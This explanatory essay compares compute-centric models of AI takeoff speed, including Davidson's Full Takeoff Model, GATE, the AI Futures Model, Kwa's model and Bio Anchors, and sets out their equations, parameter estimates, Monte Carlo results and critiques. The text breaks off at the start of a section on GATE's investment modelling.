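# Compute-centric models of AI takeoff and simplified timeline models: what each captures and what each leaves out

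## What does a takeoff model calculate, and what makes one compute-centric?

AI *takeoff* is the transition from AI that has large effects on the world to AI that can do all human cognitive work, or that far exceeds it. A takeoff model is a set of equations for estimating how long that transition takes. The length matters because governments, companies and workers could adjust to a twenty-year transition in ways they could not if it took one year. Most of the detailed models start from computing power, and these are called compute-centric.

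A *timelines* forecast gives the date when AI reaches some milestone, while a takeoff forecast gives the time AI takes to get from one milestone to a later one. Suppose AI becomes able to do a fifth of cognitive work in 2037 and all of it in 2040. The timeline to full automation ends in 2040, and takeoff lasts three years. If both dates were ten years later, takeoff would still last three years. Davidson (2023) points out in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* that if the difficulty of full automation stays fixed, a longer takeoff brings the final date closer, because partly capable systems arrive early and help with the rest of the research.

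### Where takeoff starts and stops

That report, written by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which links AI research, chip design, spending and GDP. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the task.

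Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as driving, and by 50% the transformation would already be well under way. Automating 20% of the work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since the world produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that goes to labour.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a different interval, from an Automated Coder, meaning AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, to artificial superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses an older definition of takeoff, from human-level AI to superintelligence, so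 Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier interval because he thinks there is more disagreement about the time between AI that is below human level but hugely consequential and AI that matches humans.

So a "three-year takeoff", roughly the Full Takeoff Model's median, would mean something different in the AI Futures Model. Both claims could be true of the same world, over periods that only partly overlap.

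These milestones all concern what AI *could* do, but takeoff can also be measured by AI's actual economic impact, for example by the time GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. GDP is easier to measure than the share of tasks AI can perform, but caution, regulation and slow reorganisation might hold output back while capabilities advance quickly. Davidson expects impact to lag capability for this reason, though he thinks AI well above human level might overcome the delays, and most of the impact would then come at once. He thinks the time from AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to AI that could overpower humanity may be many years shorter than his model implies. AI that could overpower humanity may even arrive first.

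### Effective compute and the feedback loop

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train or run an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

Suppose a company trains a system with 10²⁵ FLOP. Three years later it can afford 10²⁶ FLOP, and its researchers have found methods that reach the same performance with a fifth of the compute. The new training run is equivalent to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, so physical compute has risen tenfold and effective compute fiftyfold. Davidson splits physical compute into dollars spent and FLOP per dollar, so effective compute is the product of those two factors and algorithmic efficiency. Doubling all three raises it eightfold.

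A model is compute-centric when it uses this one number to measure how capable AI is. This is a substantial assumption, because it implies that a tenfold gain from better algorithms is interchangeable with a tenfold gain from more chips, and that enough compute would have produced human-level AI even with the methods of 2020. *GATE* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI's paper on its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, gives the fullest defence of this assumption. It cites scaling laws, which describe how performance improves predictably as training compute grows, and studies which found that the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. The paper also concedes that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out the supply of data.

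The models share a feedback loop. More effective compute yields more capable AI, which can take over a larger share of tasks, including tasks in AI research. Research then goes faster and improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute again.

The models differ in how many ways AI feeds back into its own development. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up chip design as well as software research, and it enlarges the economy, which can then pay for bigger training runs. In GATE, an imaginary planner continually decides how much of the economy's output to invest in AI. The AI Futures Model limits the feedback to software research and fixes the supply of chips in advance. Thomas Kwa's much smaller model does the same. He presented it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

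### The formulas inside the loop

Three pieces of mathematics recur. The first turns research effort into better software:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−φ)

Here S is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how well extra effort adds up when many people work in parallel, and φ measures how much harder progress gets as researchers use up the easy ideas. Economists call such a law *semi-endogenous* because research inside the model drives growth, but with φ above zero, growth dwindles unless research effort keeps rising. *GATE* takes the law from 1995 work by the economist Charles Jones, and Kwa also uses a version of it.

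Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced roughly 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which corresponds to a φ of 0.8 when λ is set to 1. With that φ, once efficiency has doubled, the same research effort produces growth at 57% of the earlier rate, and effort must rise by about 74% to restore the pace.

Research needs several inputs at once, chiefly people's labour and compute for experiments. The usual way to combine them is a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

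output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K and L are the two inputs, and a is the weight on K. ρ determines how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, output = K^a × L^(1−a), in which a 1% rise in K always adds about a% to output, however scarce L is. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

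The choice makes little difference when the inputs change moderately, but a large difference when one input grows a millionfold. If the inputs have equal weight and one is multiplied by 100, Cobb-Douglas output rises by a factor of 10, and it has no ceiling as that input keeps growing. With ρ = −0.5, Davidson's best guess for how well one task substitutes for another, output rises by a factor of only 3.3 and can never exceed 4 times its starting level, even with an unlimited supply of the abundant input. The AI Futures Model combines labour and compute with a median ρ of −0.15, which is close to Cobb-Douglas. With that value, the same hundredfold increase raises output by a factor of 6.8, and the ceiling is about 100 times the starting level.

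Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, covers partial automation. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

If a project needs 100 days of human work and f = 50%, people still have 50 days of work to do, so the project goes twice as fast. At 90% they have 10 days left and it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99% they have one day left and it goes 100 times as fast. Most of the gain comes as f approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 51% speeds the work up by about 2%, while going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed.

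The law assumes that no amount of extra AI work on the automated tasks can substitute for work on the remaining tasks, which is the limit of a CES function as ρ approaches negative infinity. Davidson's model allows some substitution, so the gain from automation is at least a factor of 1/(1 − f). With ρ at −0.5, the gain is at most the cube of that figure, or a factor of 8 at 50% automation.

A tenfold speed-up of people's work speeds up research by less than tenfold, because experiments still need compute. Suppose labour and compute combine by Cobb-Douglas and labour has an exponent of 0.25, which is within the range Kwa considers. Automating 90% of the labour speeds up people's work tenfold, so it multiplies research output by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. Automating 99% multiplies it by 3.2. Under the semi-endogenous law with λ at 1, software progress is 1.8 or 3.2 times faster at first, then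 slows as ideas get harder to find, unless automation or compute rises further.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so modellers run Monte Carlo simulations. They draw each uncertain value at random from a plausible range, run the model, and repeat this many times (10,000 in Davidson's case). The share of runs that produce an outcome, such as a takeoff shorter than one year, gives its probability.

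### From Moravec to Bio Anchors

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the case for computing power, against the prevailing view, in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). While working on computer vision in the early 1970s, he had found his mainframe far too slow for even simple stereo vision. As Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his adviser John McCarthy held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. A set of notes filed under McCarthy's initials, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would lead to human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The main dispute about compute-centric models is still whether more compute is enough or whether progress depends on ideas that no amount of compute can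 replace.

Moravec later estimated the requirement. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* he compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and judged its work equivalent to 1,000 million instructions per second. He took the whole brain to be 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil's estimate was a hundred times higher, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023.

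These estimates concern the power to *run* a mind. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked instead how much compute it would take to *train* one. Her report, which Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, released for comment, is generally known as Bio Anchors. It estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose impact would at least equal that of the Industrial Revolution. For the requirement, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered six readings of what "training" a brain might have cost. Epoch AI's summary gives these medians, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms:

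| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
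| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, tasks of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. Cotra also projected what developers could afford. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 up to a cap. Her median date was about 2050.

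That date now looks late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander examines why, using John Crox's comparison of the report's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year when they had expected it to grow by about 30%. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input, which she based mainly on one study of image classifiers. The middle of her range was about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, above the largest system of 2020. Effective compute would take 22 years to grow that much at 3.6 times a year, compared with 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

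A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. This objection is harder to settle than Alexander's point, because a growth rate can be checked after five years, but nobody can check an estimate of the requirement until someone trains a system that plainly qualifies. Still, the episode shows that one neglected growth rate can shift a 200-page model's forecast by a decade or more.

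### Compute-centric models, large and small

A model built on effective compute doesn't need to be large. Kwa's model has eight parameters and the AI Futures Model has 33, but in both, effective compute determines how much of AI research AI can do. It is more useful to compare where each model gets its requirement for full automation, how much it explains rather than assumes, and where it stops.

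| Model | In one line | Source of the requirement for full automation | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Links compute, research, automation and GDP, with rules for how investment grows | Biological anchors | AI that can do all cognitive tasks, with a rough estimate beyond |
| GATE (2025) | Lets a planner choose investment in AI to maximise the value of consumption | Biological anchors, which users can change | Growth of the whole economy under automation |
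| AI Futures Model (2025) | Follows coding and research skill inside a leading AI project | The trend in METR's time horizons | The limits of intelligence, well past superintelligence |
| Kwa's model (2026) | Reduces AI research to one automated share that rises with effective compute | Estimates of the share already automated and how fast it rises | Near-total automation of AI research, which it approaches but never reaches |

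There are two other kinds of model besides these four. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future, and its simplest form doesn't use compute as an input. Models of a software intelligence explosion, such as the one by Davidson and Tom Houlden, start when AI has taken over AI research and calculate whether AI software then improves ever faster on a fixed stock of chips.

The newer models differ from Bio Anchors in where they get the requirement. The AI Futures Project thinks that Moravec, Kurzweil and their successors have a surprisingly good record, but that by 2025 benchmarks offered better evidence than the brain does. It therefore extrapolates METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It then guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In his note for METR, Kwa argues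 that time horizon is too poorly defined for the forecast to depend on it so heavily, and that rough estimates of how much AI already speeds up researchers' work would constrain the forecast better.

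## How does the Full Takeoff Model arrive at about three years?

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run. He puts the distance at about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the speed, before AI helps with the research, at about half an OOM a year, which gives a takeoff of eight years. A fuller simulation of human investment lengthens this to twelve years, adding automation cuts it to five, and allowing for uncertainty about the inputs brings the median down to three.

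### How large is the gap?

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² FLOP and training AI that can do all of them would take 10³⁶. He calls this difference, a factor of 10,000, the *effective FLOP gap*. He borrows Moravec's picture of a landscape that slowly floods as AI improves, where arithmetic and chess are already under water and art and science are on high ground. The gap is how much further the water must rise to cover all the land once it has covered a fifth of it.

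Nobody can measure this, because nobody has trained either system. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* collects eight kinds of indirect evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for full automation | Sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Differences in training compute between domains | About 5 OOMs, perhaps 8 | 4 |
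| Gains from more training within one domain | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3 OOMs, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across species | About 3 OOMs, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Length of the tasks used in training | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |

The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so if full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap can't exceed 12 OOMs. Davidson also judged that scaling up the best systems of the time by a factor of 300, to about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the maximum gap to 9 OOMs.

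The evidence from language models is more impressionistic. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson assumes that better algorithms contributed another factor of three, for a total gain of 2.5 OOMs in effective compute. Judging by the improvement users saw between the two models, his "extremely rough sense" was that two more jumps of the same size, or about 5 OOMs, would separate a model able to do 20% of language tasks from one able to do them all. Go allows a firmer calculation because players have ratings. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the best player, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Crossing this human range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. But crossing the human range in one game is much easier than crossing it in every kind of paid work.

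Training compute can differ widely between domains, even for systems of similar size. GPT-1 took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 2 × 10²³, or 20,000 times as much. If some jobs can be automated by systems like GPT-1 and others only by systems like AlphaStar, this difference alone makes the gap more than 4 OOMs.

Evidence from brains suggests a much smaller gap. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concludes that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in size equals about 24 such steps, so it would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. He supposes that this would take a worker from being able to do less than 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them. A neural network ten times larger needs about 100 times more training compute, because it performs ten times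 more arithmetic per example and needs ten times more examples. That makes the gap 2 OOMs. The gap is only 1 OOM if training compute rises in proportion to size, as the compute for a lifetime's learning does in a larger brain.

A weakness of this calculation, which Davidson himself points out, is that it puts all ability on one scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Computers have always been far better than people at some tasks and useless at others, so AI might use such strengths to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. The comparisons with chimpanzees and rats have the same flaw.

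A better argument for a small gap is that jobs combine many tasks. Giving a presentation involves finding sources, making a plan, writing, checking and speaking. An AI that can only write up a plan is of little use if someone must first put the plan into a special format for it. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks and every job needs 90 of them, but it isn't worth bringing AI into a job until AI can do 80 of the 90. Then almost no automation happens until AI can do most of the 100 tasks, and soon afterwards it can do whole jobs. Davidson's definition of "readily" strengthens this argument, because it excludes any task that would take more than a year of reorganisation to hand over to AI.

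The last line of the table concerns what Bio Anchors calls horizon length. If AI can be trained for the first fifth of the work on one-second tasks, but the rest requires training on year-long tasks, the gap is at least 7.5 OOMs, since a year has about 30 million seconds. Davidson doubts that the required task lengths differ by that much, and he gives the concept little weight.

From this evidence, Davidson estimates a gap of 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The estimate also depends on how hard full automation is. If it takes only 10³⁰ FLOP, he guesses a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs, and if it takes 10³⁸ or more, 5 to 6. The evidence is thin for such an important number, and a reader who distrusts the brain comparisons could defend 6 as easily as 4.

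### Eight years, then twelve

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. This holds only if the rates are continuous, in which case 100% a year means growth by a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 OOMs, each year.

Davidson expects all three to grow faster once governments, investors and technology companies "wake up" to what AI is worth. In 2023 he estimated annual AI investment at tens of billions of dollars, though he thought systems short of full automation could add tens of trillions a year to world output. He assumes the waking up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. After that, spending follows steeper paths that he chose by looking at other industries in a hurry.

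Davidson splits spending on the largest training run into the world's spending on AI chips and the share of those chips that the run uses. He expects world spending to double about every three years. His evidence includes the growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War, which mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year. The share can rise much faster, because a developer only has to buy or rent chips that already exist. Davidson thinks the largest run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing capacity. In 2022 that left room for the share to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, and he expected this room to shrink to 1 or 2 by 2030.

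| Component | Growth per year after waking up | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 31% | Cumulative research spending grows at 25%, and each doubling of it yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency |
| FLOP per dollar | About 23% at first, then faster | Annual research spending grows at 17%, and each doubling of the cumulative total yields about 5 doublings |
| World spending on chips | 22% | Growth of chipmakers and of wartime industry |
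| Share of chips in the largest run | 72%, until it reaches its limit | A guess about engineering obstacles |

Hardware improves slowly at first because the formula depends on cumulative spending. When growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total's growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%, because the total has built up over decades. The software figure was deliberately cautious. In most measurements, algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that progress towards general AI was slower. He noted that a less cautious assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years.

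The starting rates in the table add up to 148% a year, or 0.64 OOMs, close to the 0.7 that Davidson reports. (He also says the share of chips triples each year, but his 72% rate is only a doubling.) Once the share hits its limit, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. If the rising share covers 1 OOM of a 4-OOM gap, the other components must cover 3, which takes about eight years at 0.4 a year. If the gap is only 2 OOMs, the rising share covers half of it and the crossing takes two to three years. At the growth rates in Bio Anchors, crossing 4 OOMs would take 11 to 15 years.

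The calculation so far is a rough one. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the Full Takeoff Model itself, which Epoch AI programmed and put online with adjustable inputs. The model runs in small time steps. At each step it computes the effective compute of the largest run, looks up what share of tasks AI can then do, calculates how much research gets done, and updates software, chips, spending and GDP for the next step. It also includes delays that the rough calculation leaves out. A new chip design may require a new factory, and a rise in annual chip production takes time to enlarge the total stock. Twice as many researchers also achieve less than twice as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. In the full model, with automation still switched off, takeoff in the best-guess scenario takes about 12 years. One can read this as the length of takeoff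 in a world that builds ever better AI but only uses it for demonstrations.

### What automation adds

Switching automation on cuts the twelve years to about five because of how the model calculates output when AI does some tasks and people do the rest.

When AI automates a share x of the tasks, the minimum gain is a factor of 1/(1 − x), as in Amdahl's law. This assumes that AI produces as much at those tasks as people did and that those people move to the remaining tasks.

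The AI systems can also produce far more at their tasks than people did, since running more copies is cheap. How much this helps depends on ρ, the substitution parameter in the CES function. With unlimited AI, the extra gain is a factor of 1/(1 − x)^(−1/ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 2. Multiplying the two gains gives a maximum of 1/(1 − x)³.

| Share automated | Minimum gain | Maximum gain |
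|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same formula applies to the economy and to the research that improves software and chips. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it may be able to do 40% of those in research. At 40%, the formula gives a gain of between 1.7 and 4.6 times. This gain multiplies the effect of any extra people and money going into research. If human effort doubles and automation doubles how much each hour contributes, research input rises fourfold. Automation also raises GDP, and spending on the largest training run grows with it.

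Progress doesn't speed up in proportion to these gains, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Automation makes progress about 2.5 times faster on average over the crossing. Most of the acceleration comes late. In the median simulation, software takes 2.4 years to double when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away. The doubling time of world output falls from 8.4 years at the five-year mark to 0.7 years at the end. Davidson warns that the GDP figures overstate growth, because he ignored the delay between developing AI and putting it to use.

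The model also limits what any number of AI systems can achieve. It assumes that machines and equipment do a fixed share of the tasks, and that neither people nor AI can replace them. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would multiply GDP by about 6 and the pace of hardware research by about 100. Software research is limited in a similar way by the compute available for experiments, so a laboratory with a million researchers could still have to wait for its chips to finish testing their ideas. These limits hardly matter early in takeoff, when human labour is the scarcer input, but they determine how fast growth and research can become by the end.

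The Full Takeoff Model also allows developers to make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the AI, which affects the date of takeoff more than its length. A smaller model can often give better answers if it thinks for longer. Davidson cites an experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger would have. On his best guesses, a world able to train AI that can do every task could also run about ten trillion copies of it, and some of that capacity could make up for a training run that is 1 to 3 OOMs too small. Including this trade-off brings full automation forward by about five years.

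### From five years to three

All of these figures use one best guess for each input. For the Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson also gave every input a cautious and an aggressive value. In each of the 10,000 runs, an input is equally likely to be drawn from the range between its cautious value and best guess or the range between its best guess and aggressive value. The draws are linked, so runs with fast growth in software spending tend to have fast growth in hardware spending too, and runs with an easy target for full automation tend to have a small gap.

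Two things shorten the median takeoff from five years to about three. The first is a constraint on the inputs. When a run has a low requirement for full automation and a wide gap, the 20% threshold falls so low that AI should already have passed it. Davidson redrew the inputs whenever a run implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortened takeoff to about four years. Takeoff shortens by another year because of runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so that most of it is already automated when takeoff begins.

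The table gives the length of takeoff in years for AI research and for the whole economy. All results are conditional on full automation by 2100.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, AI research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Lower training requirement, whole economy | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower training requirement, AI research | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
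| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Takeoff lasts longer when measured in AI research because research reaches 20% automation earlier, before the acceleration has set in.

In 2023 the model's median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors gave with the same distribution of training requirements. The model gave a 10% chance of full automation by 2029 and at least a 10% chance that it would not happen before 2100. Many people thought the median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP was far too high, so Davidson reran the simulation with a median of about 10³¹. The median date moved to 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. These dates are now mainly of historical interest because several inputs, especially algorithmic progress, turned out too low, and a later rerun with newer inputs gives different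 dates.

The fastest takeoffs don't need a sudden breakthrough. In most runs that take less than a year, the gap is small and the largest training run still uses a tiny fraction of the world's chips. One company could then buy most of a year's output from a leading chipmaker and train a system with 100 times more compute than any before it, crossing a 2-OOM gap in a single training run. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares progress that is continuous but very fast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

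Davidson's own probabilities, in the last rows of the table, are spread more widely in both directions than the model's. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a jump that the model can't represent. He put the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for the time it takes to deploy AI, move workers to new tasks and gather data. None of this accounts for a deliberate decision to slow down. He made these adjustments by eye, and in his post on the report's takeaways he expected to find them unreasonable in hindsight. He still thought takeoff would last more than ten years only if full automation were extremely hard, requiring around 10³⁸ FLOP or more.

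### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation sooner. With the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from 4 OOMs to 6 lowers the 20% threshold from 10³² to 10³⁰, so AI that can do useful research arrives years earlier. Takeoff then takes longer because there are more OOMs to cover, but AI helps with the research throughout. When Davidson adjusted the gap in this way, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years.

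The relationship is different when the requirement for full automation changes. If full automation is easier than people think, it comes sooner and takeoff is also faster, because there is less room for a wide gap and more room to increase the share of chips. Whether "slow takeoff means short timelines" therefore depends on what is held constant.

The result is less certain outside the model. Davidson can widen the gap and hold everything else fixed, but in reality whatever makes the gap wide may have other effects too. Suppose the last 80% of tasks are hard because AI is difficult to fit into human organisations. That difficulty would also reduce how much partly capable AI contributes to research, so a slow takeoff could come with a late finish after all.

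Part of the effect also comes from a shortcut in the code, which spaces the thresholds for 5%, 10% and 50% automation around the 20% threshold in proportion to the gap. Suppose we raise the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ FLOP and leave the 20% threshold at 10³². The gap grows from 4 OOMs to 7, and the threshold for 5% automation falls from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP. The easiest tasks now take about a twelfth as much compute to automate, and the world in the model wakes up more than two years earlier. There is no obvious reason why the easiest tasks should need less compute because the hardest ones need more.

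### The case for longer timelines

The most sustained criticism is Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*. Kannegieter accepts the model's central feedback loop but gives five reasons why full automation would take longer to arrive. Not all of them affect the length of takeoff, because a delay lengthens takeoff only if it comes after AI reaches 20% automation. An earlier delay moves the whole of takeoff to a later date.

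Kannegieter's most basic objection is to the premise that enough compute would have produced general AI with the algorithms of 2020. He argues that such systems find correlations in their training data and can't form abstract rules that carry over to new situations. As evidence he cites the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles designed to defeat memorisation. In November 2023 the best program solved 31% of the hidden puzzles, while people averaged 84%. But in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on this first version of the test. Because o3 relied on methods developed after 2020, its score doesn't vindicate the premise, but it does show that AI could overcome the specific failure Kannegieter pointed to. His related claim, that companies won't hand safety-critical work to systems that occasionally fail in strange ways, doesn't depend on the puzzles and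 is harder to dismiss.

Kannegieter also observes that the equation for effective compute leaves out data. AI-generated text may contaminate the internet, lawsuits may put books and images off limits, and much expert knowledge was never written down. Davidson lists this omission among his framework's limits but doesn't think it clearly favours a longer takeoff. Takeoff is slower than the model predicts if good data accumulates slowly, but it could be faster if the bottleneck is data that people or AI can produce quickly once they try.

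The objection about GDP concerns the automation formula. The minimum gain of 1/(1 − x) requires AI to match the output of the people it replaces, but replacing them can be profitable even if it doesn't. Kannegieter imagines a trader who earns a bank $150,000 a year and costs it $100,000 in salary. A program that earns $140,000 and costs nothing is more profitable for the bank, although it trades less well. If the trader then finds no equally productive job, the economy has lost output. This is a fair objection to the claim that automating half of all tasks at least doubles GDP. Kannegieter adds that even a cut from 2 times to 1.5 would weaken every part of the feedback loop. The objection matters less for takeoff than it first appears, because GDP affects the loop only through the money available for chips and research. Davidson agreed in a reply to critics that displaced workers would not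 find new tasks at once. He expected this to matter mainly in the wider economy, where AI might replace a whole occupation such as trucking, and much less in AI research, where it would take over parts of each researcher's job.

To account for duplicated research, the model raises research effort to a power. Davidson sets the power at 0.7, so doubling the effort makes progress 1.6 times faster. Kannegieter argues from published estimates for machine learning that it should be nearer 0.1, so that doubling the effort adds only 7%. With the other best guesses unchanged, this delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter on the review got a delay of only two to three years with faster settings, and made the better point that an assistant who doubles each researcher's speed doesn't add researchers who might duplicate each other's work. The same applies to AI researchers if a laboratory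 runs fewer copies at higher speed. Changing the power alone probably exaggerates the delay. If so much past effort was wasted, the rest must have been more productive than Davidson assumed, so the model's estimate of that productivity would have to rise too.

The remaining argument concerns Taiwan, where TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion would delay progress by about 20 months, while other manufacturers caught up. The model doesn't include such an event, but a one-off delay of that size is small compared with a range of outcomes from under a year to more than twelve years.

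Davidson himself raises evidence that counts against the three-year figure more than most of these. Computers took decades to get from the level of human beginners to that of champions in chess, Go and draughts, which gives reason to doubt that they will cross the human range in nearly all paid work in less than ten years. He answers that people who earn a living at these games span a much narrower range of skill than all players do, that investment in game-playing programs grew slowly, and that the programs did nothing to speed up their own development. The last answer is the strongest, since the feedback loop accounts for more than half of the reduction from twelve years. The three-year figure therefore depends heavily on AI being useful to AI researchers well before it can replace them.

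The model also fixes in advance how fast spending grows before and after investors "wake up" at 6% automation, regardless of whether a company would profit from the next training run. Davidson called this "a significant weakness of the report". A user would have to change the settings by hand to represent investors who had woken up by the time AI could automate 2% of tasks, or who doubted the returns at 20%. GATE addresses this by having a planner weigh investment against consumption.

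## What changes when GATE lets the economy choose its investment in AI?

In GATE, a planner runs the world economy and decides each year how much of the world's output people consume and how much goes into chips, AI research, and ordinary capital such as factories and buildings. AI spending therefore has no preset path, and it rises when the planner expects it to be worthwhile.

The planner, a standard device in the economics of growth, tries to make all present and future consumption as valuable as possible. By default, the planner discounts the future by 5% a year and values consumption of c per person at

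(c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

with η at 1.45. This formula makes each extra dollar count for less as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much as before. Investing in AI takes consumption from people who are fairly poor and gives it to people who will be much richer, so it has to pay very well to be worthwhile.

Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought GATE was better than earlier takeoff models at representing how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories.

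### From investment to effective compute

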